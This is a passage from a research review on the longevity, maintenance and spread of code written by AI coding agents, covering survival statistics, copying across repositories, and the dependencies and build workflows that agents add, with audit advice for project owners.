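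The table sorts the 88 analyses by their results with errors clustered in this way.

| Code and comparison | Lasts longer than human code | No clear difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants, across projects | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised assistants, within projects | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin, across projects | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, within projects | 0 | 22 | 0 |

If the lines were treated as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses of Devin across projects would have found that its code changes sooner. To see how many such results chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the pull request labels 500 times and repeated the analyses. The shuffled data rarely produced as many "lasts longer" results as the real data did for the supervised assistants. Devin's three "changes sooner" results were no more than chance would produce.

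The finding for supervised assistants therefore holds up fairly well, at least in direction, but it depends heavily on Copilot. Copilot's lines were about a third less likely to change at any moment than human lines in the same projects (0.65, 0.46–0.95). No other agent's interval excluded 1. Only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, so the comparison could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more, and the lack of a clear difference does not show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code.

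The data has a larger gap for Claude Code, which made only 31 of the pull requests here because its users often commit directly. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about how long its code lasts. They also cover only code merged before August 2025, and current agents may write code that ages differently.

The researchers also analyzed their own data with approximations of the other teams' methods. Following Xia and Miller's method, they too found no significant difference (0.92). With a version of Popescu and colleagues' method, the share of lines unchanged after three weeks ranged from 77.2% for Cursor to 96.1% for Copilot, with human lines at 91.7%. Claude Code and Devin fell below the human figure, as in the original study. When the researchers compared code within the same projects, only Copilot's code still differed from human code, and it lasted longer. Differences in measurement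 therefore probably explain much of the disagreement, although different projects and periods may account for some of it.

An average is also a weak guide to any one project. In wandb/weave, a tool for developing AI applications, 17.2% of the supervised assistants' lines changed, compared with 93.2% of the human lines. In lyqht/mini-qr, which makes QR codes, 73.3% of the assistants' lines changed, compared with 1.3% of the human lines. Some of these groups had only a few dozen or a few hundred lines, so one commit could determine the result.

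### A changed line may still be there

All these figures count an edited line as no longer surviving, even if the edit was trivial. In the reanalysis, 18.8% of the edits to a line's content changed only its spacing. One commit to lingo.dev, a translation tool, restyled 128 lines that Devin had written so that they would pass an automatic check. By the usual definition, all 128 lines were no longer surviving, although most of the code kept the same structure.

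The share of lines deleted is much smaller than the share changed. With each line counted equally, 20.1% of supervised-assistant lines, 21.5% of Devin lines and 25.0% of human lines changed during the study. The first change was a deletion of the line or its whole file for 36.3% of the changed supervised-assistant lines, 39.5% of the changed Devin lines and 40.7% of the changed human lines. Multiplying these shares gives deletion rates of roughly 7%, 8% and 10%. The true rates are somewhat higher, because developers may have edited some lines before deleting them.

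If the 200-line parser from the earlier example followed the average for supervised assistants, about 160 lines would be unchanged at the end of such a study, about 25 would have been edited, and about 15 would be gone from the main branch. A real parser would probably not match these averages because its lines would tend to change together, since a maintainer might leave the whole file alone for years or replace it in an afternoon.

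Even the 15 deleted lines would remain in the project's history, and probably in its releases and outside copies, so a contribution can last longer than survival figures indicate.

An unchanged line may work well, or it may belong to a function that no program calls. Git records when people edit a line, but not whether a computer ever runs it. To find out which of the agent's surviving lines are active, a project needs other evidence, such as coverage reports from tests or logs from running systems.

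### Does agent code need more repair?

Xia and Miller found the clearest difference between agent and human code in why lines changed. They classified commits by purpose and estimated how often each kind changed a line. Bug fixes changed agent lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines (hazard ratio 1.49, 1.05–2.12), but after 180 days they had changed only 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

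In a month-by-month analysis of whole projects, the odds that a commit was a repair were about 8% higher when agents' share of the project's code had been 10 percentage points higher the month before. The increase also appeared in commits made by people. This association could arise if projects turn to agents when they are already having trouble.

Rahman and colleagues are more doubtful, because the answer depends on how researchers decide what a commit was for. Many studies look for words such as "fix" in the commit message. The commit that restyled Devin's code had a message beginning with "fix:", so a keyword rule counts it as a bug repair. On 618 commits that a researcher had labelled by hand, the team's keyword rules agreed poorly with the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.38). Three language models agreed with them much more closely (0.69 to 0.71), about as well as two people agreed with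 each other.

After correcting for errors in the models' majority labels, the team estimated that about 24% of the commits that changed lines from supervised assistants, Devin or humans were defect fixes. When they repeated Xia and Miller's comparison on their own data, the hazard ratio for repairs was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither result was statistically significant.

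These results weaken Xia and Miller's finding but do not refute it. Xia and Miller used a more careful classifier, which agreed almost perfectly with a person on 100 commits (a kappa of 0.94), and their data run into 2026. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, whose work Rahman and colleagues summarise, also found that agent code needed more repair, with 3.68% of agent pull requests needing a follow-up fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Agent code plausibly needs somewhat more repair, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

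### How long introduced defects remain

A defect can outlast many changes to the code around it, so some researchers track the defects themselves. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits by five AI tools from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They checked the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code before and after each commit with programs that look for suspicious patterns. They attributed an issue to the commit if it was new and lay on a line the commit had changed. Then they looked for the same issue in the latest version of the repository.

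About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Most (89.3%) were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but need not cause a failure. An example is an error handler that hides every error. Another 6.0% were likely to make a program fail, such as references to variables that don't exist, and 4.7% were possible security problems. The tools also removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

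Of the 464,900 issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues left is about the same after nine months as in the first three, whereas the oldest group should have the fewest left if developers removed issues at a steady rate. One possible reason is that developers fix what they notice early and leave the rest alone. The table is not enough to show whether this is correct, because the groups contain different projects and tools and the researchers did not follow one group over time.

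Individual cases fit that explanation. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, a developer corrected an overly broad error handler from Claude Code within hours. An unused variable in the PDF editor Stirling-PDF lasted one day. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, and the error remained for over three weeks. Devin added a call with an undefined variable to the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, and it lasted 42 days. A request without a time limit that Devin committed in December 2024 was still there when the researchers checked. It can wait forever if the server does not answer, but it causes no trouble while the server works.

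The 22.7% is approximate. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were real problems, and that the automatic check had correctly judged whether an issue was still present in about 85% of cases. An issue can also disappear because someone deleted the file for another reason. Because Liu and colleagues tracked only issues from AI tools, their figures do not show whether human developers' mistakes disappear any faster.

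### Who maintains the code

Agents seldom maintained their own code in the 215 repositories. Where they did, revoking an agent's access would leave its code without a maintainer. The reanalysis by Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that first changed an agent's lines, or 83.7% if commits with a trailer naming an agent also count as agent work. When an agent made the first change, it was almost always the agent that had written the code.

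Agents' share of follow-up work depends on the period and on what researchers count. Agents made 25.5% of the follow-up pull requests that changed Devin's code within 30 days of a merge, and 13.3% of those that changed the supervised assistants' code. People did most of the follow-up work under every combination of period and measure the team tried.

Xia and Miller found a much larger role for agents, whose commits made nearly half of the changes to agent lines in their projects. A likely reason for the difference is that they chose projects with sustained agent use and followed them into 2026. Agents' share of maintenance may therefore be growing, although people still made more than half of the bug fixes to agent lines. Xia and Miller also counted lines rather than commits, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because agents' share in the 215 repositories was less than 10% when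 counted by lines.

Half of Devin's changes to its own code came within 2.8 days of the merge. One of the researchers read 20 of these commits and judged that 14 continued the original work, by finishing the same feature or fix or doing the next item in a series. Copilot's changes to its own code came after a median of 42 days, and most of the 20 that the researcher read were new maintenance work. An owner who revokes an agent's token within a few days of a merge should therefore check whether the agent had finished the task. If the owner revokes it at day 90, as in the parser example, unfinished work is less likely, and the main loss is any maintenance the agent would have done later.

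## How code spreads through forks, copies and dependencies

Survival figures describe only the repository that merged the code. The code can also spread when other people fork the project, copy a file from it, or install one of its releases as a dependency. A maintainer who later wants to find the code has different evidence in each case. Nearly all measurements of this spread cover software in general, because no study seems to have followed agent-written code beyond the repository that first accepted it.

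### Forks

A fork begins when someone presses GitHub's fork button or uploads a clone to another location. A fork made after the parser was merged includes it, but an earlier fork gets it only if its owner later pulls in the original project's changes. If the project deletes the parser on day 95, each fork that has it keeps it until the fork's owner pulls in the deletion.

Forks carry more identifying information than copies or dependencies. Every inherited commit keeps its hash, author, date, message and trailers, so a search for the merge commit's hash will find the agent's code in any fork that has it, unless the fork's owner has rewritten the history. But information the original project lost, such as an agent's name dropped in a squash merge, can't be recovered from the commits a fork inherits.

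GitHub lists only the public forks made with its Fork button. Finding the others requires comparing commits across hosting services. World of Code, the index that Khosravani and Mockus searched for traces of agents, does this by grouping repositories that share commits. In *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (2021), Reid, Eng and colleagues used the index to find projects that still contained vulnerable code after the original had been fixed. They started from three commits that fixed known vulnerabilities, listed the earlier and later versions of the repaired files, and checked which version each project had in its newest commit.

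| Origin of the file | Projects with an unfixed version | Projects with a fixed version | Projects with some other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIOT, an operating system | 1,113 | 1 | 950 |
| QEMU, a machine emulator | 3,767 | 21 | 2,361 |
| LZ4, a compression library | 36,284 | 12,042 | 7,443 |

The QEMU fix changed one line, and more than two years later only 21 projects had the corrected file. Many of the unfixed projects appeared to descend from old, unmaintained forks, though some showed recent activity. The counts of unfixed projects are probably too high, because Reid and colleagues treated every version before the fix as vulnerable, including any that predated the flaw. In the RIOT case they also searched for a test file that the fix had changed. The last column contains projects whose developers had edited the file, and it is impossible to tell from a file hash whether the flaw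 is still there. An owner who searched for the agent's parser by file hash would face the same uncertainty about edited versions.

### Copied files

When a developer copies a file from one repository and commits it to another, the second repository receives only the file's content, including any licence notice or comment inside it. It does not receive the original commit message, which may have had a trailer naming the agent.

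In the file-copying study mentioned earlier, He and colleagues detected copies by looking for identical blobs. A blob that occurs in two unrelated projects suggests that someone copied the file. They listed about 2.2 billion blobs in World of Code that occur in more than one project, or 7.4% of all blobs. They then drew a random 0.1% of all commits and counted a commit as a copy if it added a listed blob that had already appeared elsewhere. After they combined near-duplicate records of the same change, such as those a rebase leaves behind, they had 690,500 copy events.

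The earliest appearance of a blob points to the commit it came from. The source project is harder to determine because forks and mirrors contain the same commit. The researchers ranked candidate projects by age, popularity, activity and how closely the project owner's name matched the commit author's. One of them checked 502 results by hand and found that 89.5% were correct.

Two projects can also have identical files without copying. A language model that categorized the events put 28.9% of them in a group for the output of code generators, common default files and coincidence. The next largest groups were images and other interface files (14.6%) and configuration and build files (11.4%). Vendored libraries made up 7.0%.

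Few developers explain why they copy a file, and the 3,660 commits the team found with a usable explanation are not a representative sample. In 57% of these commits, a developer was copying a patch from one related project to another. In 23%, the developer vendored a dependency, meaning they copied it into the project, because its maintainers were slow or had left something broken. That was the reason for 70% of the vendored libraries, while only 11% were there so that the project could build offline or reproduce an old build. Developers therefore intended to change many of the files they vendored.

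### What copies record about their origin

An origin counted as documented if the commit message, a linked discussion or the file itself pointed to a specific source, such as a web address or a commit hash. Only 4.3% of the events had a documented origin, and only 2.0% also identified a version. These shares include the coincidental matches, which have no origin to document. Excluding them and a small group of unclear cases raises the shares to only about 5.5% and 2.5%.

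| Kind of copy | Origin documented | Version documented | Median age of the source | Source over a year old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and driver files | 21.9% | 20.5% | 155 days | 37.0% |
| Vendored libraries | 10.5% | 2.3% | 107 days | 31.4% |
| Exchange between forks | 10.3% | 8.9% | 7 days | 23.4% |
| Configuration and build files | 3.7% | 1.3% | 91 days | 31.2% |
| Single algorithms and utilities | 2.2% | 1.1% | 141 days | 34.1% |
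| All events | 4.3% | 2.0% | 155 days | 38.5% |

Copied hardware files are the most likely to have a recorded origin, because people who maintain versions of the Linux kernel routinely cite the commit they are porting. The parser in the example would probably count as a single utility, since the company took one file instead of a whole library. Almost 98% of copied single utilities have no recorded origin.

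The age in the table is the time from when the copied version first appeared to when someone copied it. At the overall median of 155 days, a copy of the parser would appear more than two months after the owner revoked the agent's token on day 90. The code is often older than its measured age, because any edit restarts the count.

Copies linked to a pull request had a median age of 2 days, compared with 175 days for the others. Only 4.8% of the copies had such a link. The difference may be because a pull request prompts someone to ask where a file came from and whether a newer version exists, or because projects that require pull requests are more careful in general.

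Licence terms can get lost when code is copied without its history. He and colleagues listed 41,777 copied files whose source and destination projects had licences that seemed incompatible. They reviewed the 326 files copied into the most popular projects and confirmed 39 real conflicts. One was in Discourse, an online discussion platform, which contains a file from a project with a different licence but has no record of where the file came from.

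### Why exact matching misses edited copies

A blob search finds only unedited copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) uses a standard classification of similar code that shows how much such a search misses. The examples apply the classification to the parser.

| Relation to the original | Example |
|---|---|
| Same code, apart from spacing, comments and layout | The company adds its own notice at the top of the file |
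| Same structure with different names or values | It renames the function to fit its own conventions |
| Some statements added, removed or changed | It adds a check for empty log lines |
| Same behaviour from different code | It rewrites the parser in another style |

All four examples, including the first, have a different blob ID from the original, so a search for the original's ID would miss them. It would also miss a copy made by pasting 50 of the 200 lines into an existing file.

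According to *Beyond Dependencies* (Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus, 2024), a blob search will find a copied file if the developer commits it unchanged and edits it afterwards, because the original version is in the destination's history. If the developer edits the file before the first commit, the search finds nothing.

Comparing the text or structure of files could find edited copies, but comparing every pair is too slow for a census. World of Code held about 16 billion blobs at the time, which makes more than 10²⁰ pairs. An owner looking for copies of one parser has an easier task, since each candidate file only has to be compared with that parser. The owner's main difficulty is getting access to the candidates, many of which are in private repositories.

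Exact matching may work even less well for agents' code. *More Code, Less Reuse*, a January 2026 study of agents' pull requests, notes that agents often add functions to a project instead of duplicating whole files, so comparing file hashes is too coarse. It adds that language models tend to produce code with the same behaviour but different text, which existing tools recognise poorly.

### How much copying there is

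Jahanshahi and colleagues counted every exact copy in an earlier version of the index and found 23.9 billion cases in which a blob that first appeared in one project later appeared in another. These cases involved 1.08 billion different blobs, or 6.9% of the total, so the average copied blob reached about 22 other projects. About 80% of the 108 million projects contained at least one blob that had first appeared in another project.

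The count leaves out ordinary forks, but the index treats forks that have diverged widely as separate projects, so the 23.9 billion probably includes some files that those forks inherited. It must also include many coincidental matches of the kind that He and colleagues found, since a default file can occur in a huge number of projects. Counting edited copies would raise the figure. The data end around 2022, before agents were committing code in large amounts.

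The rate of copying also depends on the programming language. Within two years of their creation, 18.5% of Perl files and 15.2% of C files had appeared in another project, compared with 6.4% of Python files, 5.5% of JavaScript files and 3.0% of Kotlin files. One possible reason is that some languages have good package managers, which let developers declare a dependency instead of copying. In JavaScript, the share of copied files fell faster after npm appeared in 2010, but this is only an illustration, since other things also changed in those years.

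### Vulnerable code in copies

No tool proposes updates for a copied file, so a known vulnerability can stay in it for years. PointCloudLibrary, a library for 3D data, contained code from the compression library zlib, and a vulnerability in that code remained for nearly nine years after others had reported it.

To see how common this is, He and colleagues used a second dataset, which contains the affected files before and after the fix for 15,732 entries in CVE, a public list of known vulnerabilities. They searched the whole index for commits that had copied one of the vulnerable versions and found 17,314. Vendored libraries accounted for 88% of these, and exchange between forks for most of the rest. Of the copies with a severity score, 80% had a vulnerability rated high or critical.

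Between 47% and 84% of the vulnerable copies later received a fix. A blob search gives only a minimum, based on projects that later contained the exact repaired file, and a maximum, based on all projects that changed or replaced the vulnerable version, even for an unrelated reason. The range was 44% to 83% for vendored libraries and 71% to 86% for exchange between forks. Where both dates were known, the median delay between the original fix and the later change in the copy was 640 days.

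Copies in packaged software were repaired no more often. The study identified 65 cases in which a project that seemed to be distributed as a package had copied a file with a known vulnerability. None adopted the exact repaired file, and only seven made a change that could plausibly have served as a substitute.

These results depend on someone having found the flaw, published it and linked it to a fix. That is much more likely for a famous library than for a parser in a small project, which may partly explain why vendored libraries make up so much of the count. If the agent's parser had a flaw that the owner fixed without announcing it, the company with the copy would have no advisory to look up.

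### Dependencies

A project creates a dependency by naming a package in its manifest, and new code from that package can then arrive without anybody choosing it. If the manifest accepts any version from 2.0 up to 3.0, the next fresh installation may fetch version 2.4, which contains the parser. An exact version number or a lockfile delays this until someone updates it.

Each release includes the package's name and version, so anyone can search for them in public manifests and lockfiles. A project that depends on the library only through another package may not list it in its own manifest, and the manifests of private projects are not visible to outsiders. The library's owner can therefore find many of the projects that received the parser. The name and version do not show who wrote the code, so the people who run those projects would have to check the library's repository to learn that an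 agent was involved.

Projects differ greatly in how many packages they use. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, a 2025 comparison of ten package ecosystems, found that projects had an average of 30.9 direct dependencies in npm, 13.7 in Rust's Cargo, 5.4 in Java's Maven and 4.2 in PyPI. *PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 PyPI packages and found an average of only 2.6 direct dependencies, probably because it covered a different set of projects. The packages also had an average of 129.6 transitive dependencies (the dependencies of their dependencies, and so on), counting a package each time it appears in the same tree.

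To find out how far a release spreads, its owner has to count the packages that depend on it. The PyPI figures allow a rough estimate. Packages there have an average of 2.6 direct dependencies each, or about 984,000 in total, but only 57,767 different packages appear anywhere in the dependency trees. A package with any dependants therefore has about 17 direct ones on average, and at least 320,000 packages (85%) have none within PyPI. The 57,767 packages appear about 48 million times in the trees, an average of roughly 830 times each. The average number of separate dependants is lower, because a package can appear more than once in the same tree.

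Even among packages with dependants, the number of dependants varies widely around the average. For example, gdal, the geographic library mentioned earlier, has more than 20,000 dependent repositories and is available through 43 package collections. Counts based on PyPI alone also leave out finished applications and company systems, which install packages without publishing any. Judging by the PyPI figures, a release of most packages will probably reach few or no other packages, but these figures are a poor guide to how many people run it.

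Dependency lists also miss files that one package has copied from another. Wyss and others, cited by He and colleagues, found 6,292 npm packages that contained another package without declaring it. Of these, 207 had vulnerabilities that npm's own checking tool could not detect.

### The same file in two projects

Suppose an agent submits the same 200-line parser to two projects, and both merge it unedited. One is a little-used tool whose package has no dependants. The other is a widely used library with 300 direct dependants, each with 20 dependants of its own, none of them shared. These numbers are invented to illustrate the combined effect of forks, copies and dependencies.

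The little-used tool has two up-to-date forks, and one company has copied the parser, so the parser file is now in four repositories. If all four are public and nobody has edited the file, one search for its blob ID will find every copy.

The widely used library publishes a release with the parser. Half of its direct dependants accept new versions automatically, so 150 packages take the release the next time someone installs them. The release can reach another 3,000 packages through those 150. A search for the blob ID finds the library's repository but none of the 3,150 packages, because their repositories list the library or one of its dependants by name and don't contain the parser itself. To find these packages, the owner also has to search dependency records.

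Now suppose the agent had worked only on the little-used tool, and the library's maintainers had copied the parser from there. The next release of the library would reach the same 3,150 packages. None of them declares the little-used tool as a dependency, so its owner would still see no dependants. To discover the spread, the owner would have to find the copy in the library and then look up the library's dependants. The owner would probably not find the copy if the library's maintainers had edited the file before committing it.

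Large projects copy files from small ones. Jahanshahi and colleagues examined a sample of 640 million copies and classed projects as large if they had over 100 commits and 10 stars, small if they had fewer than 10 commits and no stars, and medium otherwise.

| Where the file first appeared | Share of all projects | Share of copied files | Copied by at least one large project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | 1% | 32% | 19.0% |
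| Medium project | 37% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Small project | 62% | 18% | 3.4% |

Files from small projects are less likely to end up in large ones, but small and medium projects were the source of 47% of the files that large projects had copied. The percentages in the last column are too low, because the sample contains under 3% of all copies and a file may have reached a large project through a copy outside the sample. A project with many stars may also have few dependants, so the table doesn't show how many systems received each file. It does show that the size of the original project is a poor basis for deciding not to trace a contribution.

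### Studies of agent-written code

Research on agent-written code has mostly examined it only in the repository where an agent committed it. For example, *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (May 2026) examined later commits to 508 agent-created files in 100 repositories, but did not look for copies of those files in other projects.

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a study of how AI-written code spreads. According to its abstract, defects from AI tools spread to more files and repositories when review is shallow, but the paper's results do not measure this spread. They cover the share of AI-written files in 1,000 popular GitHub projects and the types and severity of vulnerabilities that the researchers attribute to AI.

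Those attributions are also weak because the researchers had no commit labels and relied on a detector that was right for 71.8% of files in a test with equal numbers of human and AI files. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled about 29% of the human files as AI-written. In the real projects, the share of files it labelled as AI-written ranged from 25% in Java to 45% in TypeScript. False positives could account for many of those labels, and perhaps all of them in Java.

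Wang and colleagues suggest that nearly identical insecure code turns up in unrelated projects because developers use the same models. If so, two similar parsers may have no connection except the model that wrote them, and a search for similar code would wrongly count one as a copy of the other. The same problem affects text written for agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, an October 2026 census, found that 3.4% of projects' instructions for agents shared a paragraph word for word with those of at least two other owners. The match alone does not show whether people copied the paragraph or a tool generated it each time.

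Existing data would allow a better study. Khosravani and Mockus found agents' commits in the same index that the copying studies used. Researchers could list the blobs (exact file contents) that those commits introduced, discard any that already existed elsewhere, and look up which projects later added the rest. They would have to restore the forks that Khosravani and Mockus removed to avoid counting the same commit twice. The study would cover only unedited copies of files from agents that leave a trace, but it would give a first minimum estimate of how much agents' code is copied.

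Such a study would also need to wait for copying to happen. Most agent commits date from 2025 or later, and more than a third of the copies He and colleagues found had a source over a year old. Agent code could spread less than other code if developers ask an agent for a new parser instead of copying an old one. Spread through dependencies is less likely to decline in this way. Agents already contribute to packages with many dependants, which receive the code in the package's next release.

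## Dependencies, build scripts and agent instructions that agents add

In the parser example, the parser takes up 200 lines, the build workflow about twenty, and the new dependency one. The parser does the same thing until someone edits it, but other people can change the package that the dependency brings in, and the workflow runs with the project's credentials. An agent can also write an instruction file with directions for later agents working in the repository. A few lines of this sort can affect a project more than a large amount of ordinary code, and they stay in effect after the agent's token is revoked.

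### How often agents add dependencies

In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) found that 345 (1.3%) of the 26,760 agent pull requests they searched in AIDev added a new dependency. Together, these added 2,128 dependencies, 75% with a stated version. The most common additions were testing and development tools, which a project's users often never install. Maintainers merged 198 of the 345 pull requests.

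In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) report percentages that imply about 24,000 dependency additions in the same dataset, eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang found. They covered seven package ecosystems and Twist and Zhang only four languages, but that probably explains just part of the gap. The rest may come from differences in how the teams identified new dependencies from fragments of manifests. How often agents add dependencies is therefore uncertain, even in this well-studied dataset.

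### Known vulnerabilities in the versions agents choose

Singla and colleagues examined 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. For each package that a pull request added or updated, they looked up the chosen version in a public database of vulnerabilities. They counted the version as vulnerable only if the flaw was public before the pull request was opened, so the pull request's author could have known about it. The net effect in the table is the number of changes that fixed a known vulnerability, by updating or removing a package, minus the number that introduced one.

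| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Vulnerable versions among these | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable versions with a patched release available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable versions that need a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect | −98 | +1,316 |

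The figures for major versions matter most to an owner who finds such an entry after the agent has gone, because a new major version may break the code that uses the package. More than a third of the agents' vulnerable choices could therefore require changes to the project itself. However, critical flaws made up a smaller share of the vulnerabilities introduced by agents (12.0%) than of those introduced by people (23.3%).

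The net effect is a poor basis for comparing agents with people. Singla and colleagues call the study preliminary and did not match the pull requests by task. Human pull requests averaged about ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for agents, so a few large clean-ups could account for many of the human fixes. Removals made up about 37% of the human changes and 29.5% of the agents', which gave people more chances to remove a vulnerable package. The difference in vulnerable choices (2.46% against 1.64%) depends less on clean-up work, but could also reflect different tasks.

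The study also included pull requests that maintainers never merged, so not all of the 924 vulnerable choices entered the projects. Even a project that depends on a vulnerable version may never call the faulty part of the package.

### What one entry installs

If a Python manifest names only pandas, a data analysis library, the installer also fetches five packages that pandas needs. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, measured this effect in projects that agents create. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 programming tasks in each of four languages, ran each finished program in a clean environment, and compared the packages the agent declared with those the installer fetched and those the program loaded.

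The gap between declared and installed packages was largest in JavaScript, where the installer fetched an average of 11.4 packages for each one declared in the agent's first manifest. About 62% of the packages that the programs loaded were missing from that manifest, although the prompt asked for a complete list. About 49% of the packages in the manifest were never loaded during the test. In Python, the installer fetched about two packages for each one declared.

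Vangala and Malik warn that security scans never examine the undeclared packages. This is too strong for projects with a lockfile, which normally lists indirect dependencies too, but the warning is a good reason to check the lockfile instead of the manifest. The study did not compare agents with people, who also often leave indirect packages out of a manifest. The test recorded only one run of each program, so some packages that seemed unused may be needed for other inputs.

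Some of the packages were unnecessary from the start. Claude Code declared at least one outside package 91.8% of the time on tasks that the researchers judged solvable with the language's standard library. When they gave it the same task three times, it never declared the same set of packages in all three runs, so an owner cannot reconstruct a lost dependency list by running the agent again.

The agents here were building new projects, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Twist and Zhang's 1.3%. Twist and Zhang also found that many of the new packages came from a few pull requests that set up whole projects. Agents may add dependencies much more readily to an empty repository than to an established one.

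### Versions that are old when they arrive

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested whether agents choose current package versions. They call a dependency entry stale if it does not allow the package's latest release, as when it pins an exact older version. A range that includes the latest release is therefore not stale. Each of their 60 tasks described a feature without mentioning a package, and each agent attempted every task three times.

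Claude Code with the Opus 5.5 model wrote a stale version in 42 of the 146 runs where it declared the expected package (29%). OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). Both wrote stale versions every time they wrote a GitHub workflow. Excluding the workflow tasks, the rates were about 10% and 22%. Neither agent wrote stale versions for npm or PyPI packages, mostly because they used commands that look up the latest release. Workflow files have no such command, so the agents wrote version numbers from memory. One example was version 4 of GitHub's checkout action, a ready-made step that fetches a project's files, when version 7 was current.

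A stale version isn't always a mistake. For a project that had to run on Java 7, both agents usually chose an old version of the Kotlin language on purpose. Stale versions aren't necessarily vulnerable either, and Sharma and colleagues did not count how many were.

YUL, the paper's tool, checks each dependency entry against the package registry before the agent can save it. It rejects stale versions and nonexistent packages, whose names an attacker could register. With YUL installed, agents ended on the latest release in 93% of the stale Opus runs and 96% of the stale DeepSeek runs. DeepSeek sometimes treated the tool's message as a possible attack because the versions in it were newer than the model's training data. YUL checks an entry only when the agent writes it, so an entry that passes can become outdated the following week, and by then the agent may not have access to correct it.

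### The time-zone package after day 90

Suppose the manifest in the example accepts any version of the time-zone package from 3.0 up to 4.0. On day 90, the owner revokes the agent's token. On day 120, the package's maintainer transfers the package to a stranger, who publishes version 3.6 ten days later. The next person who installs the log library without a lockfile gets version 3.6, and its code runs with that person's permissions. Revoking the token doesn't prevent this, because installing the library never required the token, and the new code arrives without any change to the log library itself.

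An exact version number would have kept 3.6 out, but it would also have kept out security fixes until someone edited the manifest entry. Deleting the parser on day 95 would have helped only if the maintainer had also deleted that entry. Even then, the published release would still list the requirement, so anyone who installed that release would still fetch the time-zone package. The project would have to publish a new release to drop the requirement.

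An audit should therefore first check whether the project still needs the package. If the parser was the only code that used it, or the standard library can do the same work, the owner can remove the entry. If the package must stay, the owner should check who publishes it now, which other packages it brings in, and which future versions the entry accepts. The owner should also look up known vulnerabilities again, because new advisories may have appeared since the merge. Finally, the owner should list the published releases that contain the requirement.

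### Build workflows and infrastructure files

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) found changes to build and deployment configuration in 2,383 of about 33,600 agent pull requests (7%). Nearly all of these changes (97%) were to GitHub Actions workflows. Maintainers merged 67.8% of the pull requests with configuration changes and 71.8% of the others. Workflow runs succeeded about equally often in both groups. A workflow that runs successfully may still have access to credentials it doesn't need.

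Reviewers may see these files alongside ordinary code. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that about 4.5% of agent pull requests change both an application and its deployment infrastructure, and reports that these pull requests are harder to integrate. In the parser example, a maintainer who spends an hour on the parser could easily only glance at the workflow.

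Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, looked for security weaknesses in configuration changes made by agents. They extracted 16,370 changes from 4,064 pull requests in AIDev. The changes were to build configuration, infrastructure files, shell scripts and files likely to contain secrets. Two language models read the added lines and flagged patterns that suggest a risk. The results cover 16,112 of the changes, in 4,022 pull requests. The models flagged 8,701 weaknesses in total, with at least one in 38.9% of these pull requests.

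Most of the weaknesses (82.3%) concerned code from outside the project, such as installation commands without a version and actions identified by a movable tag. A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag such as "v4", which the action's owner can point at different code at any time. Using a full commit hash instead prevents this. The agents in Sharma and colleagues' test wrote movable tags in every workflow run. Such a tag can leave a project on an old major version while still letting people outside the project change what the workflow runs.

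On 376 human-labelled changes, about 91% of the models' flags were correct, and the models found about 78% of the real weaknesses. The study did not examine human pull requests, so it cannot show whether agents write riskier configuration than people do. Movable tags are also common in human-written workflows. The 38.9% figure covers only pull requests that touched these sensitive files, and the rate across all of the agents' work would be lower.

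The models also flagged 294 possible passwords and keys. The researchers judged 74 to be real credentials, and a reviewer or security tool had warned about only 14 of those. All 74 were in pull requests attributed to agents, but people had added about 50 of them and agents the other 24. Revoking an agent's token does not disable these credentials. The owner has to replace each one separately, because deleting it from the current files leaves it in the repository's history.

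### The workflow after day 90

Suppose the workflow in the example tests the library after every change and publishes a release when a maintainer adds a version tag. It uses an outside action, identified by the tag "v2", and a registry token that the project stores as a secret. When a maintainer corrects a spelling mistake on day 130, GitHub starts the workflow, gives it a new temporary token for the repository, and downloads whatever code "v2" points to that day. The action can use the temporary token and any secret that the workflow passes to it.

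If someone has taken over the action's repository and moved the tag, their code runs inside the project's build. During a release, it might be able to alter the package that users receive. The log library's history would contain no suspicious commit, because the changed code is in another repository.

To audit the workflow, the owner should check which events start it, especially whether an outsider's pull request can, and compare its permissions and secrets with what the job needs. A workflow that only runs tests rarely needs to write to the repository or publish packages. The owner should also replace tags with full commit hashes and look for commands that download the newest version of a tool. If the owner learns that an action was compromised, they also have to check every release the workflow built while the action was compromised.

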